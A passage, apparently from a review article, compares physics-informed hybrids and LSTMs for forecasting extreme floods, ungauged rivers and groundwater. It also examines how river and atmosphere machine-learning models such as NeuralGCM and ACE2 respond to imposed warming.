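The best-studied hybrid for rivers gives the LSTM a different job. The LSTM never predicts flow. It supplies the parameters for HBV, a Swedish process-based model that treats a basin as a few connected buckets for snow, soil water and groundwater. Snow melts in proportion to how far the temperature is above a threshold. The soil passes on a share of the rain that depends on how wet it is:

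water passed on = rain × (soil water / soil capacity)^β

When the soil is half full, it passes on a quarter of the rain if β = 2 and half if β = 1. The groundwater buckets then drain at a rate proportional to their contents.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which one LSTM sets the parameters for 16 copies of HBV running side by side, each with its own 13 parameters. The hybrid averages their flows and spreads the result over the following days, which takes two more parameters, so the LSTM produces 16 × 13 + 2 = 210 numbers. Only two of the 13 parameters, including β, can change from day to day. Training adjusts the LSTM to match the final flow to the gauge. The buckets have no maximum size, so the hybrid, like the mass-conserving LSTM, has no ceiling on its forecasts.

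### Five hundred basins with the floods removed

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared this hybrid with an ordinary LSTM and with plain HBV on 531 US basins. They trained on the years that stayed below the 5-year flood and tested on those that exceeded it. An LSTM forecast uses the previous 365 days of weather, so they also removed a year between each training and test period. This left 9,489 basin-years for training and 3,429 for testing. They trained the LSTM and the hybrid on all the basins together, but calibrated HBV separately for each basin. The LSTM's forecast was the median of five networks trained from different random starting weights.

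Over all test days, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. Most of those days were ordinary, so the main analysis covers 17,580 flood peaks, grouped by return period. The LSTM was slightly better than the hybrid on peaks below the 25-year flood and about equal to it above that level. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. On these rare floods, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons and the LSTM in three, with four ties. If the ten untied comparisons were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The differences between the models were also smaller than the spread between seeds.

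For floods beyond the 50-year level, every model was wrong by about 60%, so a typical forecast for a flood of 100 mm a day would be about 40 mm. The models differed slightly, but none would have given useful warning of how high the water would get.

The models missed the largest floods for different reasons. The LSTM could not forecast more than a calculated maximum of 83.9 mm a day, and its highest forecast in any basin was 78.9 mm. The hybrid was better on floods above the 100-year level in a cluster of very wet basins in the Pacific Northwest. Of the ten basins in that cluster with the worst errors, seven had floods too large for the LSTM to predict, whatever the rainfall.

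The hybrid and HBV forecast higher peaks than the LSTM, but their peaks were still too low. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined four of the largest events. In two of them, enough rain fell, but HBV has no fast route from rain to river, so it divided the water among slow-draining buckets and flattened the peak. The hybrid can move water to the river faster by adjusting β, but β had already reached its allowed limit. In the other two, both in Oregon, the river carried more water than the recorded rain. Either the gauges missed rain or older snow melted, and a model that conserves water can't produce a flood from water missing from its input. The LSTM did better in dry central basins, where water from short, violent storms runs straight off the surface, which also fits HBV's lack of a fast route.

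Holding out the largest floods makes the test harsher than practice, because a flood agency would keep those records, and removing them lowers the highest flow the LSTM can predict. Kratzert and colleagues found that when the flood years are kept, very few flows exceed this ceiling for a network trained on many basins. The test is gentler than practice in another way, because the threshold for holding out a flood differs from basin to basin. A 100-year flood in a dry basin may be smaller than an ordinary flood in a wet one, and the LSTM was trained on both, so its training data already included flows as large as many of the held-out floods. HBV was calibrated separately for each basin and did not have this advantage.

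### Studies that favour the hybrid

Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, reached a different conclusion with a newer version of the LSTM-HBV hybrid, using the same US data collection and again testing on floods outside the training range. The hybrid beat the LSTM on floods at or above the 5-year level, and its lead grew as the floods became rarer. For the 50-year flood and above, its median NSE was 0.06 higher, and it had smaller peak errors in 80% of events. Song and colleagues suspect that mass balance and simple proportional flows between the buckets make the hybrid less prone to underestimate peaks, but comparing a hybrid with an LSTM can't isolate the effect of either feature.

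The two groups had already argued about this during the journal's open review of the earlier study. Chaopeng Shen, who co-wrote the paper by Song and colleagues, questioned the earlier study's results and pointed to the training software. One program trains the LSTM to predict only a single day from each stretch of weather, and the other trains it on the whole sequence. In *Response to CC1* (2024), Acuña Espinoza defended both the hybrid and the design of the experiments as correct. Whoever is right, if the choice of software, training loss or version of HBV can decide which model wins, the physics has no larger an effect than choices that have nothing to do with physics. Song and colleagues also found that the training loss mattered more for the hybrid than for the LSTM, so a hybrid with a poorly chosen loss may look worse than it is.

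In *Beyond Observed Extremes*, Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025) used physics only as an input. They calibrated three process-based models on 416 basins in Central Europe, then gave an LSTM the simulated snow, soil water and groundwater along with the weather. They held out years with floods above the 10-year level. The scores below are medians over the basins, and a negative peak error means the forecast was too low.

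| Model | NSE, held-out years | Peak error, smaller floods | Peak error, held-out floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.52 | −51% | −66% |
| GR4J, a model with four parameters | 0.61 | −41% | −54% |
| LSTM | 0.59 | −43% | −60% |
| LSTM with HBV's simulated water | 0.65 | −36% | −55% |
| LSTM with GR4J's simulated water | 0.64 | −36% | −56% |

The simulated water improved the LSTM everywhere, but by less on the held-out floods than on the smaller ones. The advantage shrank quickly once a flood was more than twice the largest in training. GR4J, which has no neural network, had the smallest median underestimate on the held-out floods. Every model underestimated the smaller floods by more than a third even though they were in the training data, so extrapolation is only part of the problem.

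Guan and colleagues trained a separate network for each basin, a practice Kratzert and colleagues warn against. Most of their LSTM-based forecasts never rose above the largest flood in the basin's own training record. The simulated water may have helped mainly by making up for the lack of data from other basins. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026), a British study, supports this reading. It also gave LSTMs the output of process-based models, but trained them on 671 basins together, and the extra inputs brought no gain over the LSTM alone. Its test years were ordinary, though, so it could have missed a benefit confined to extreme floods.

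### Rivers without gauges

A network can also face unfamiliar conditions when it is applied to a new place. Frame and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which an LSTM predicted rivers missing from its training data better than traditional process-based models predicted rivers they had been calibrated on. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) instead compared the LSTM with the LSTM-HBV hybrid in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*.

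When randomly chosen basins were held out, the hybrid came close to the LSTM or beat it, depending on the weather data. Most of those basins still had nearby basins in the training set. When whole regions were held out, so that the nearest training basin could be far away, the hybrid predicted daily flow better than the LSTM.

In theory, physical constraints should help when a whole region is missing from the training data. The LSTM must then estimate both how an unfamiliar basin responds to rain and how that response differs from those of the basins it was trained on. The hybrid starts with a rough model of the response, so it has to estimate only the parameters. The same reasoning suggests that the hybrid's advantage should shrink as gauge coverage improves, as it did when the hidden basins were chosen at random.

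Both results that favour the hybrid come from the group that developed it, and Kratzert, whose work established the LSTM as the standard for rivers, co-wrote both studies that found no clear benefit from physics. Independent replications would help. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest training and testing on different basins next. A flood larger than any on record in a river without a gauge would combine both difficulties, and flood agencies have the least other information in that case.

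### Groundwater: physics on the past or on the future

In the river tests, the models receive the measured weather for the day they predict, which a forecast made a year ahead doesn't have. *Physical knowledge on historical data matters more than enforcing physical constraints* (Lehembre, Audigane and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with 12 wells in one French river basin. The recurrent networks received up to five years of monthly water levels, rain and evaporation, and predicted the water level for the next 12 months.

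The physics comes from Gardenia, a process-based model in which rain passes through a soil store and a transfer store before reaching the groundwater. Only the groundwater level is measured, so the network also has to estimate the two hidden stores. Lehembre and colleagues turned Gardenia's equations into a soft constraint and applied it to the historical months, the forecast months, both or neither. The scores are root mean squared errors averaged over the wells, for four types of recurrent network. The bidirectional types read the history forwards and backwards.

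| Where the penalty applies | GRU | Bidirectional GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| Past only | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Future only | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Past and future | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

Applying the physical equations to the historical months lowered the error for all four network types, though only trivially for the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Applying them only to the forecast months raised the error for three of the four, probably because future rain is unknown. In the historical months, the equations link measured rain to measured groundwater, which helps estimate how much water is still moving down through the soil. That water determines much of next year's groundwater level. In the forecast months, the equations can only relate the network's own estimates to one another.

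The evidence is thin because Lehembre and colleagues trained each network with one random seed and tested it on a single year, which gives 12 monthly values per well. They held out no extremes, so the study tests the value of physics in ordinary conditions. Their comparison with other methods is weaker still. For each well, they report whichever configuration of the physics-informed and plain recurrent networks did best on the test data, and the physics-informed network had more configurations to choose from. It came first on 5 of the 12 wells. They also describe it as an 83% improvement on Gardenia, but that figure matches the share of wells on which it beat Gardenia (10 of 12), not a reduction in error.

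### Whether the hybrid still follows its equations

A hybrid's network can end up modelling what its equations were meant to model, as in the earlier example of the draining store. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues developed a test for this, using hybrids in which an LSTM can change every parameter of a bucket model each day.

The hybrid's LSTM can keep the parameters constant if the equations are right, but has to keep changing them to compensate if the equations are wrong. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measure how much it does this by the entropy of its internal states over time, which is low when the states barely move and high when they spread widely. As a reference, they use an LSTM of the same size that predicts flow directly. If the hybrid has higher entropy than the reference, its equations make the task harder.

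The first test used synthetic rivers, where water drains from a store S at the rate S^1.2 / 24. A hybrid with the true equation found the right parameters and kept them almost constant. Another hybrid had the wrong equation, S / k, plus an overflow limit, and it fitted the flow just as well by lowering k whenever the flow was high.

Ignoring the overflow, k must be 15.1 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm to match the true outflow. If a storm fills the store to 300 mm, the true outflow is 39 mm a day. If the network was trained only on storage up to 100 mm and keeps k at 9.6, the lowest value it learned, the hybrid predicts 31 mm a day, about 20% too little. Forecasts of floods outside the training range therefore depend on how the network extrapolates k.

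Álvarez Chaves and colleagues then built hybrids for the 671 British basins from three bucket models: a plausible simplification of HBV, a single bucket, and a deliberately nonsensical model in which rain first enters the deep groundwater and then moves up through the soil to the river. All three improved greatly when the LSTM set their parameters, but none beat the LSTM alone, which had the lowest entropy in 91% of the basins. The plausible model had the lowest entropy in only 8 basins. Among the hybrids, the nonsensical model had the lowest median entropy.

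In one basin they traced how the network did this. The soil store in the nonsense model overflows when it is full, and the network kept changing the store's capacity to match its contents, so the store was always full and new water ran straight through. The network also bypassed the deep store, and what remained behaved like a single bucket with a delay. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, a conference summary of this work, warn that calling such a model interpretable because of its prescribed equations is "risky at best".

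A hybrid can have low entropy without respecting its equations, as the nonsense model shows, so the method also requires inspecting the parameters. The comparison works best between models with equal accuracy, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that their models weren't equally accurate in every basin. They tested on ordinary years, so they didn't measure whether a hybrid that bypasses its equations does worse on unseen floods.

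The hybrid in the US flood tests leaves less room for this, since only two of its 13 parameters can change from day to day. But when Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let only β vary in the plausible British model, it was much less accurate than the version in which all the parameters could vary, and entropy rose. Song and colleagues found that more varying parameters improved the hybrid's scores on extreme floods while hardly changing the variables it hadn't been trained on. They took this as a sign that the physics was intact. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues are wary of that kind of evidence, because hybrids that misrepresent a basin can also agree well with outside data on such variables.

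## River models under imposed warming

No one has a record of the same river in a climate 4 °C warmer. To see how a model would behave there, researchers raise the temperatures in the historical weather data, leave the rain unchanged, and check whether the resulting change in the model's output matches physical expectations. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this kind of check metamorphic testing and justify it on the grounds that such predictions cannot be tested against observations.

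Over many years the water stored in a basin hardly changes, so river flow is roughly rain minus evaporation. Warmer air takes up more water, so with the same rain less should reach the river, except in basins with glaciers, where extra melt can raise the flow. Without glaciers, the direction of the change is clear, but its size is not. Take a hypothetical basin with 900 mm of rain a year, of which 500 mm evaporates and 400 mm flows out. If warming raises evaporation by 6%, the river loses 30 mm, or 7.5% of its flow, while a 16% rise takes away 80 mm, or 20%.

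### Two formulas for potential evapotranspiration

Much depends on potential evapotranspiration (PET), the water that soil and plants would give off if the soil never ran short. Modellers calculate it from the weather. The Hamon formula uses only temperature T and the length of the day:

PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × daylight hours × e / (T + 273.2)

Here e is the saturation vapour pressure, which measures how much vapour air can hold at that temperature. With 12 hours of daylight, PET rises 28%, from 1.86 mm a day at 10 °C to 2.39 mm a day at 14 °C.

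Evaporation also takes energy, and most of that comes from the sun. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the net radiation R, the energy that the surface gains from sunlight minus what it loses as heat radiation:

PET = 1.1 × s × R / λ

λ is the energy needed to evaporate a given amount of water. The factor s rises with temperature, from about 0.55 at 10 °C to 0.61 at 14 °C near sea level. With the same radiation, 4 °C of warming therefore raises PET by only 10%. Net radiation also grows a little, because warming changes how much heat the surface loses, but usually by less than 5%.

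Temperature-only formulas for PET work well on historical records because warm seasons are also sunny. If the air warms while sunshine stays the same, they overstate the rise in PET. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, used this flaw to test models. The temperature-only and Priestley–Taylor formulas give nearly the same PET for the past but very different PET under warming. A model that has learned how PET governs water loss should predict much less loss under warming with Priestley–Taylor PET. A model that has learned to associate warm weather with low rivers should predict about the same loss with either.

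### Six models on the Great Lakes

Wi and Steinschneider used 212 basins around the Great Lakes, 141 for training and 71 for testing. They calibrated three process-based models (HBV, the Sacramento model and HYMOD) to each basin separately, and trained three neural networks on all the training basins together: an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM from the flood tests, and a new version of the mass-conserving LSTM.

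The new version caps the water lost through the trash cell at PET and returns the excess to the river:

flow = water released by the ordinary cells + max(0, trash-cell water − PET)

Suppose the network sends 3 mm to the trash cell on a day when PET is 2 mm. Then 2 mm evaporates and 1 mm goes back to the river.

The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly on historical data. In basins and years absent from training, the median NSE was 0.68 for the LSTM, 0.65 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 0.66 for the capped version. The process-based models, which used parameters taken from a nearby basin, scored 0.47 to 0.50 on the same test.

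Wi and Steinschneider trained every model twice, once with each formula. They then added 4 °C to every day's minimum and maximum temperature, recalculated PET and kept all other weather inputs the same. The table gives the median change in average flow.

| Model | Hamon (temperature only) | Priestley–Taylor (energy) |
|---|---|---|
| Three process-based models | −17% to −25% | −6% to −9% |
| LSTM | similar to the process-based models | −20% |
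| Mass-conserving LSTM | a smaller loss than the process-based models | a larger loss than the process-based models |
| Mass-conserving LSTM with the PET cap | close to the process-based models | close to the process-based models |

The ordinary LSTM lost about as much water with either formula, so it had tied the loss to temperature. Conserving mass did not fix this, because the mass-conserving LSTM's water budget balances however the model divides water between the river and the trash cell, and warming changes that division. Only the cap links the loss to the quantity that the experiment shifted.

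The agreement between the capped network and the process-based models is partly built in, though. Process-based models also calculate evaporation from PET, so a network with a similar rule is likely to respond similarly. Wi and Steinschneider also compared the models with a satellite-based estimate of actual evaporation that none of them had trained on. They scored the match with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, on which 1 is again perfect. The trash cell of the mass-conserving LSTM scored 0.53 to 0.57, and on some days it held two to five times the estimated evaporation. The capped version did about as well as the best process-based models, which scored around 0.8. But the satellite product uses Priestley–Taylor PET, which also supplied the cap in this comparison, so this check isn't fully independent either.

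The cap also did not improve how the networks handled snow. Warmer winters bring rain instead of snow and an earlier melt, so more of the year's water should pass the gauge early. All three neural networks shifted the date by which half the year's flow has passed, but by about a week less than the process-based models did. They also reduced high flows by less. The process-based models disagreed about whether low flows would rise or fall, so the networks' low flows could not be judged against them.

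### Training on more basins

In an earlier warming experiment by the same two researchers, reported in 2022, an LSTM trained on 15 Californian basins often wrongly predicted that warming would increase river flow. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States made this mistake less often, which suggests that broader training data can help without added physics. The likely reason is that a network that has seen warm basins can apply what it learned there to cool basins that warm up. Feeding a process-based model's output into the Californian LSTM also helped, but only with some process-based models.

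Wi and Steinschneider therefore included the national LSTM in the 2024 study. On 29 basins in the Great Lakes region, its predicted flow fell by a median of 25%, which was 16 to 19 percentage points more than in the process-based models with Priestley–Taylor PET. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the first mainly tested whether predicted flow fell, while the second measured how much it fell.

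To find the source of the 25%, they compared the warmer basin with the cooler one in every pair with nearly equal rainfall among the 531 basins. At a difference of 4 °C, the warmer basin had about 20% less flow, about 20% more PET and about 9% more sunshine. Warming the same basins by 4 °C with the sunshine unchanged would raise PET by a median of only 11.5%. The national LSTM predicted roughly the change expected from moving a river south to a warmer, sunnier place, although the experiment only raised the temperature.

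As in the earlier example of rain and west wind, temperature and sunshine rise and fall together in the training data (median daily correlation 0.85), so the network has little basis for separating their effects. Adding basins from the same country preserves the pattern. The extra basins helped in other ways. The national LSTM's seasonal timing was closer to the process-based models than that of any Great Lakes network. Its predictions were also steadier when the researchers updated the fixed facts about each basin, such as its average temperature, to match the warmer weather. That change made the three Great Lakes networks predict more flow in 15% to 40% of basins.

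The comparison with the national LSTM is confounded because that model was trained on different weather data and didn't receive potential evapotranspiration (PET) as an input, although it did receive the temperature, radiation and vapour pressure from which PET can be calculated.

### A referee's objection

Daniel Klotz, who co-wrote the flood study by Frame and colleagues, refereed the preprint *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall-runoff projections* (2023). In his published report, he recommended publication but disputed what the experiment could test. He argued that adding exactly 4 °C to every day, while leaving radiation, wind, rain and vapour pressure unchanged, produces weather that no basin has had or ever will have. Statistical learning assumes that the future resembles the past, and this input deliberately breaks that assumption. His own group had not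 run such experiments because they already knew that networks can't handle arbitrary changes in how their inputs vary together. The study, he wrote, measures a plausible response with a "physically implausible" signal. He also thought it impressive that a network with only slightly more built-in structure did well on such a test.

Given Klotz's objection, the failure shows that the LSTM's response to temperature isn't causal. It doesn't show that the LSTM would lose too much water in the real climate of 2080, when humidity, cloud and rain will have changed along with temperature. The non-causal response matters more if the past correlations between these variables don't hold in the future.

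The other two referees raised related objections. Shijie Jiang objected to the term "climate change" because the study shifted only temperature and PET, and said that land-surface changes caused by extra carbon dioxide may matter more for runoff. Larisa Tarasova called the PET cap crude because water can also leave a basin underground or through human use.

In *Response to Reviewers*, Wi and Steinschneider (2023) accepted most of this criticism. They recast the work as a sensitivity analysis, put those words in the title and expanded their discussion of distribution shift. They defended their focus on PET, arguing that the true size of most responses to warming is unknown, so a test needs a case where theory predicts a difference. The preprint's abstract described physical considerations as necessary for realistic projections, but the final version says only that they "may be necessary".

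### Testing warming on an invented basin

The HydroTuring tests by Li and colleagues include one for warming. A program generates several years of weather for an imaginary basin, then makes one copy with air 3 °C warmer and another 3 °C cooler, keeping the rain the same. To pass, a model must predict less runoff in the warmer copy and more in the cooler one, each time by at least a tenth of the change in potential evapotranspiration (PET). If warming adds 100 mm of PET, runoff must fall by at least 10 mm. In a simple bucket model that conserves water exactly, it falls by 20 mm. Before adopting the test, Li and colleagues confirmed that a deliberately broken model that ignores temperature fails it.

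The test was run on an LSTM with publicly released weights, from the family of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. The LSTM's flow changed in the right direction every time, but by less than the test's threshold on three of the five synthetic weather records. In the reported run, it lost 8.8 mm of flow per 100 mm of added PET. The Great Lakes LSTM had the opposite fault and lost too much. The two networks had different training data and inputs, and neither has an equation that fixes its response to warming, so there is no particular reason to expect them to agree. The test would also have missed the Great Lakes fault, because it sets a minimum response but no maximum.

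Of the 37 tests, only 11 apply to a model that outputs only flow. The LSTM passed five of them. It didn't respond to storms before they fell, its flow became steady under constant weather, its runoff stayed within physical bounds, it produced more runoff from wet ground than from dry, and it gave the same depth of runoff when the basin was larger. It failed the tests that pushed its inputs furthest from ordinary weather. When the largest storm was made up to ten times bigger, the model sent only 35 mm of the 526 mm of added rain to the river, although the soil could hold at most 320 mm. Through two years without rain, its predicted flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day instead of drying up.

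Models with physics in their structure passed a larger share of their tests:

| Model | Tests passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Hybrid of a neural network and HBV | 15 of 21 | 71% |
| Water-conserving network, five training snapshots | 78 of 101 | 77% |
| 22 process-based models | 302 of 398 | 76% |

The shares of tests passed overstate the constrained models' advantage, because the models weren't all given the same tests. The hybrid and the water-conserving network were also tested on whether the water budget balances, a test that any water-conserving model passes almost automatically. The hybrid passed at most seven of the 11 tests given to the LSTM. These included the warming and giant storm tests, both of which the LSTM failed. That fits the lesson from the Great Lakes, since HBV has explicit equations for how PET draws water from the soil and how wet soil sheds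 rain.

Klotz's objection applies at least as strongly here. The basin is imaginary, its weather matches no real gauge, and the LSTM had to run with average or invented values for many of its usual inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always distinguish a violation of physical law from the effects of running a network far outside its training data. The details of the set-up also matter, since in an early run of the hybrid, one reasonable choice for a missing fact about the basin changed two verdicts.

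### Plausible is not accurate

Both studies test whether a model's response is plausible, which does not establish that it is correct. The Great Lakes study judged plausibility by closeness to three process-based models, which were much worse than the networks at predicting flow in new basins. Those models may have the better response to PET and still be wrong about how much water a warmer basin will lose. HydroTuring does not use them as the standard, but its thresholds are conventions, and a model can pass every test and still forecast a real river badly.

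*Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies* (Martel, Brissette and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different recommendation from a test with real observations. It compares traditional models with an LSTM trained on basins across a continent, looking at how flow responds to changes in rain and how well each model simulates analogue catchments, which are real basins that stand in for a changed climate. The LSTM did better, and Martel and colleagues judged it more suitable for climate studies. This is reasonable evidence for changes in rainfall but weaker evidence for changes in temperature. The pairs of American basins show that a basin that is 4 °C warmer today usually gets more sunshine as well, so a model can do well on analogue catchments by relying on the same association that made the national LSTM lose too much water.

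## Atmosphere models under imposed warming

Climate scientists put atmosphere models through a test much like the one for rivers. They raise the temperature of the sea surface by the same amount everywhere, usually by 2 or 4 K (a change of 1 K equals 1 °C), leave carbon dioxide (CO2) at its historical level, and compare the result with an unwarmed run. The model takes the sea temperature as an input and has to work out how the air, winds and rain respond. Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, recommend the test because it is simple to set up and because physics-based climate models agree on the main responses:

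- Land warms more than sea, because its surface is drier.
- Global rainfall rises by about 3% per K.
- The upper air in the tropics warms more than the surface, because moister air releases more heat when its vapour condenses.
- The high-altitude westerly winds strengthen, and the westerlies shift towards the poles.
- The stratosphere hardly changes. In the real climate it cools, mostly because of the added CO2, which this test leaves out.

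No observations exist for a sea that is 4 K warmer, so the reference must be a physics-based model. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) treats +3 and +4 K as out-of-distribution because sea temperature in most regions rarely varies by more than 2 K from year to year. Even +2 K is partly unfamiliar, since no training record contains a year in which the whole ocean was 2 K warmer.

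### A fluid-dynamics core and a learned emulator

Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that combines a neural network with a conventional dynamical core, which solves the equations for large-scale air movement. The version in most of these tests has grid cells about 300 km wide, far too coarse for individual clouds, so the network supplies the effects of clouds, rain and radiation in each vertical column of air. The developers trained the whole system on forecasts of six hours to five days, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. NeuralGCM receives sea temperature, sea ice and sunlight, but not CO2.

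ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a network with 450 million parameters and no equations of motion. It takes CO2 as an input, predicts the state of the atmosphere in eight layers six hours ahead, and runs for decades by rollout. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, built in corrections that exactly conserve the global mass of dry air and the global amount of water. Other corrections balance the water budget of each column and keep quantities such as rainfall from going negative, but none constrains energy. Comparing ACE2 with NeuralGCM therefore means comparing a hard-constrained network with a hybrid.

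Average surface pressure drifts in the core of NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, so Chen and colleagues held the average fixed to keep their runs stable. Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so this keeps the total mass of the atmosphere constant, much as ACE2's correction does.

### Both models at +2 K

NeuralGCM's developers ran its first warming tests in 2024. Chen and colleagues report that it reproduced several well-established responses at +1 and +2 K but departed from physical expectations at +4 K. ACE2's developers found its responses to separate changes in sea temperature and CO2 "not entirely realistic".

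Zhang and Merlis then ran both models at +2 K, along with cBottle, an Nvidia generative network that draws likely weather states for a given sea surface instead of stepping forward in time. They used AM4, a physics-based model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, as the reference.

| Response to +2 K | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global air temperature near the surface | rises by more than 2 K | rises by more than 2 K | rises by less than 2 K | rises by less than 2 K |
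| Land | warms more than the sea | warms more than the sea | warms in some places, cools in others | warms too little |
| Upper air in the tropics | strong extra warming | strong extra warming | little extra warming | little extra warming |
| High-altitude westerlies | strengthen | strengthen | mixed | mixed |
| Stratosphere | little change | marked cooling | little change | little change |
| Heaviest tropical rain, per K | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |

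NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 except in the stratosphere and in heavy rain. It also underestimated the warming near the poles and moved the tropical rain belt towards the equator. ACE2 misrepresented the Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air in the tropics, even before any warming.

All three learned models got the rise in average rainfall about right, which surprised Zhang and Merlis. They suggest that the models could learn the necessary relationships from today's weather, in which warmer air already holds more vapour and moister columns rain more. But the agreement is partly due to errors that cancel. In the tropics, heavy rain begins once a column holds about 50 mm of water, and that threshold rises in a warmer climate. The learned models raised it by less than AM4 did (NeuralGCM came closest, at about 10 mm), which produces too much rain. They also produced too little extra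 rain from the wettest columns.

### Was it the core?

Zhang and Merlis suggest that NeuralGCM's dynamical core may explain its better responses over land and in the upper tropical air, though differences in training might also explain the upper-air result. Another difference is that ACE2 takes both sea temperature and CO2 as inputs, while NeuralGCM does not take CO2. Sea temperature and CO2 rose together during the training years, so ACE2 had little basis for separating their effects. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran a version of ACE2 from 1980 to 2020 with observed sea temperatures but with CO2 held at its 1979 level. The air near the surface warmed by only about 0.3 K, because the network had attributed much of the warming to CO2. The national river LSTM made the same kind of mistake with temperature and sunshine.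 Warming the sea without raising CO2 therefore gives ACE2 a combination of inputs that conflicts with its training data, a problem that NeuralGCM avoids.

A neural network can respond to warming more realistically than ACE2 without a dynamical core. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI atmosphere models from six groups. Every group had to train on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014 and leave out CO2, because a steadily rising input can let a network identify the date and memorise when particular events happened. The models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, but their predictions diverged in the +2 and +4 K tests. According to Clark and colleagues, two of the models, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM, responded to warming more realistically than ACE2.1, a version of ACE2 trained without CO2. DLESyM's result needs some caution, because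 its sea temperature input extends over nearby land and so partly prescribes the land's response.

### Longer runs and more of them

Chen and colleagues tested NeuralGCM more thoroughly. They ran it three times for 36 years at each of +2 K and +4 K, and 20 times for one year at each of +1, +2, +3 and +4 K. The table shows the global response divided by the imposed warming, next to the average of seven physics-based models.

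| Run | Air warming near the surface, K per K | Extra rain, % per K |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, +4 K | 1.05 | 3.4 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +2 K | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +4 K | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +1 K | 1.01 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +2 K | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +3 K | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, one year, +4 K | 0.89 | 3.7 |

The paper concludes that the global responses closely match those of the physics-based models, citing an average of 0.86 K per K. That average combines a good match at +2 K with a weak one at +4 K, where NeuralGCM's air warmed by 3.0 K in the 36-year runs, compared with 4.2 K in the physics-based models. The developers had also seen the match get worse as the shift grew. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM has no land model.

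Below the stratosphere, NeuralGCM broadly reproduced the physics-based models' pattern of warming by latitude and height, with a correlation of 0.62. Including the stratosphere lowered the correlation to 0.39. NeuralGCM cooled the air above the tropics far too much and warmed the high-altitude air near the poles too much. In the physics-based models, the westerly jets of both hemispheres moved towards the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude per K. NeuralGCM's northern jet showed no significant shift, and its southern jet moved 0.64 degrees towards the equator.

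NeuralGCM's most instructive error is that it cools the stratosphere when the sea is warmed. In the real record the stratosphere did cool while the sea warmed, but CO2 and ozone loss caused most of that cooling. NeuralGCM has neither as an input, so Chen and colleagues think its network learned to cool the stratosphere whenever the sea is warm. The equations of motion did not prevent this, because the learned part of the model computes how the air is heated. Training also constrained the stratosphere weakly. Eleven of the model's 37 levels lie in roughly that region, but the training loss scored only four heights there.

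Chen and colleagues conclude that combining a dynamical core with machine learning helps a model generalise. Their experiments don't include a network without a core, so support for this claim has to come from comparisons like Zhang and Merlis's.

### The emulator does as well on the historical record

Under historical conditions, NeuralGCM's core gave it no clear advantage over ACE2. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends*, ran each model 37 times and compared its regional trends from 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5. Both models captured the fast warming of the Arctic, which the prescribed sea temperatures and sea ice largely determine. ACE2 best reproduced how the warming varies with height in the middle latitudes, and it captured the drying of southern South America, which NeuralGCM missed. NeuralGCM captured the trend in extreme heat over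 the US Midwest, which ACE2 missed, and neither model captured the trend over the US Southwest.

Rucker and colleagues offer two explanations for ACE2's success. NeuralGCM's network may have to compensate for faults in its core, and ACE2 may benefit from receiving the CO2 level as an input. If the second is right, the CO2 input improves ACE2's results when CO2 and sea temperature rise together but worsens them when they don't. Most of the years compared were in both models' training data, so the comparison doesn't test robustness. *AIMIP Phase 1* also shows the limits of comparisons on past data, because models that agreed on the past diverged under warming. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) states in its subtitle that reproducing the training record "does not imply physical consistency".

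The study also weakens the case for using AM4 as the reference in the warming tests. Physics-based models overestimated the observed warming of the upper tropical air, while ACE2 and NeuralGCM matched it. Physics supports extra warming there, but the exact amount in AM4 is a poor target. A learned model that warms this air slightly less than AM4 at +2 K could be more accurate. ACE2's cooling over land is still an error, because it has the wrong sign.

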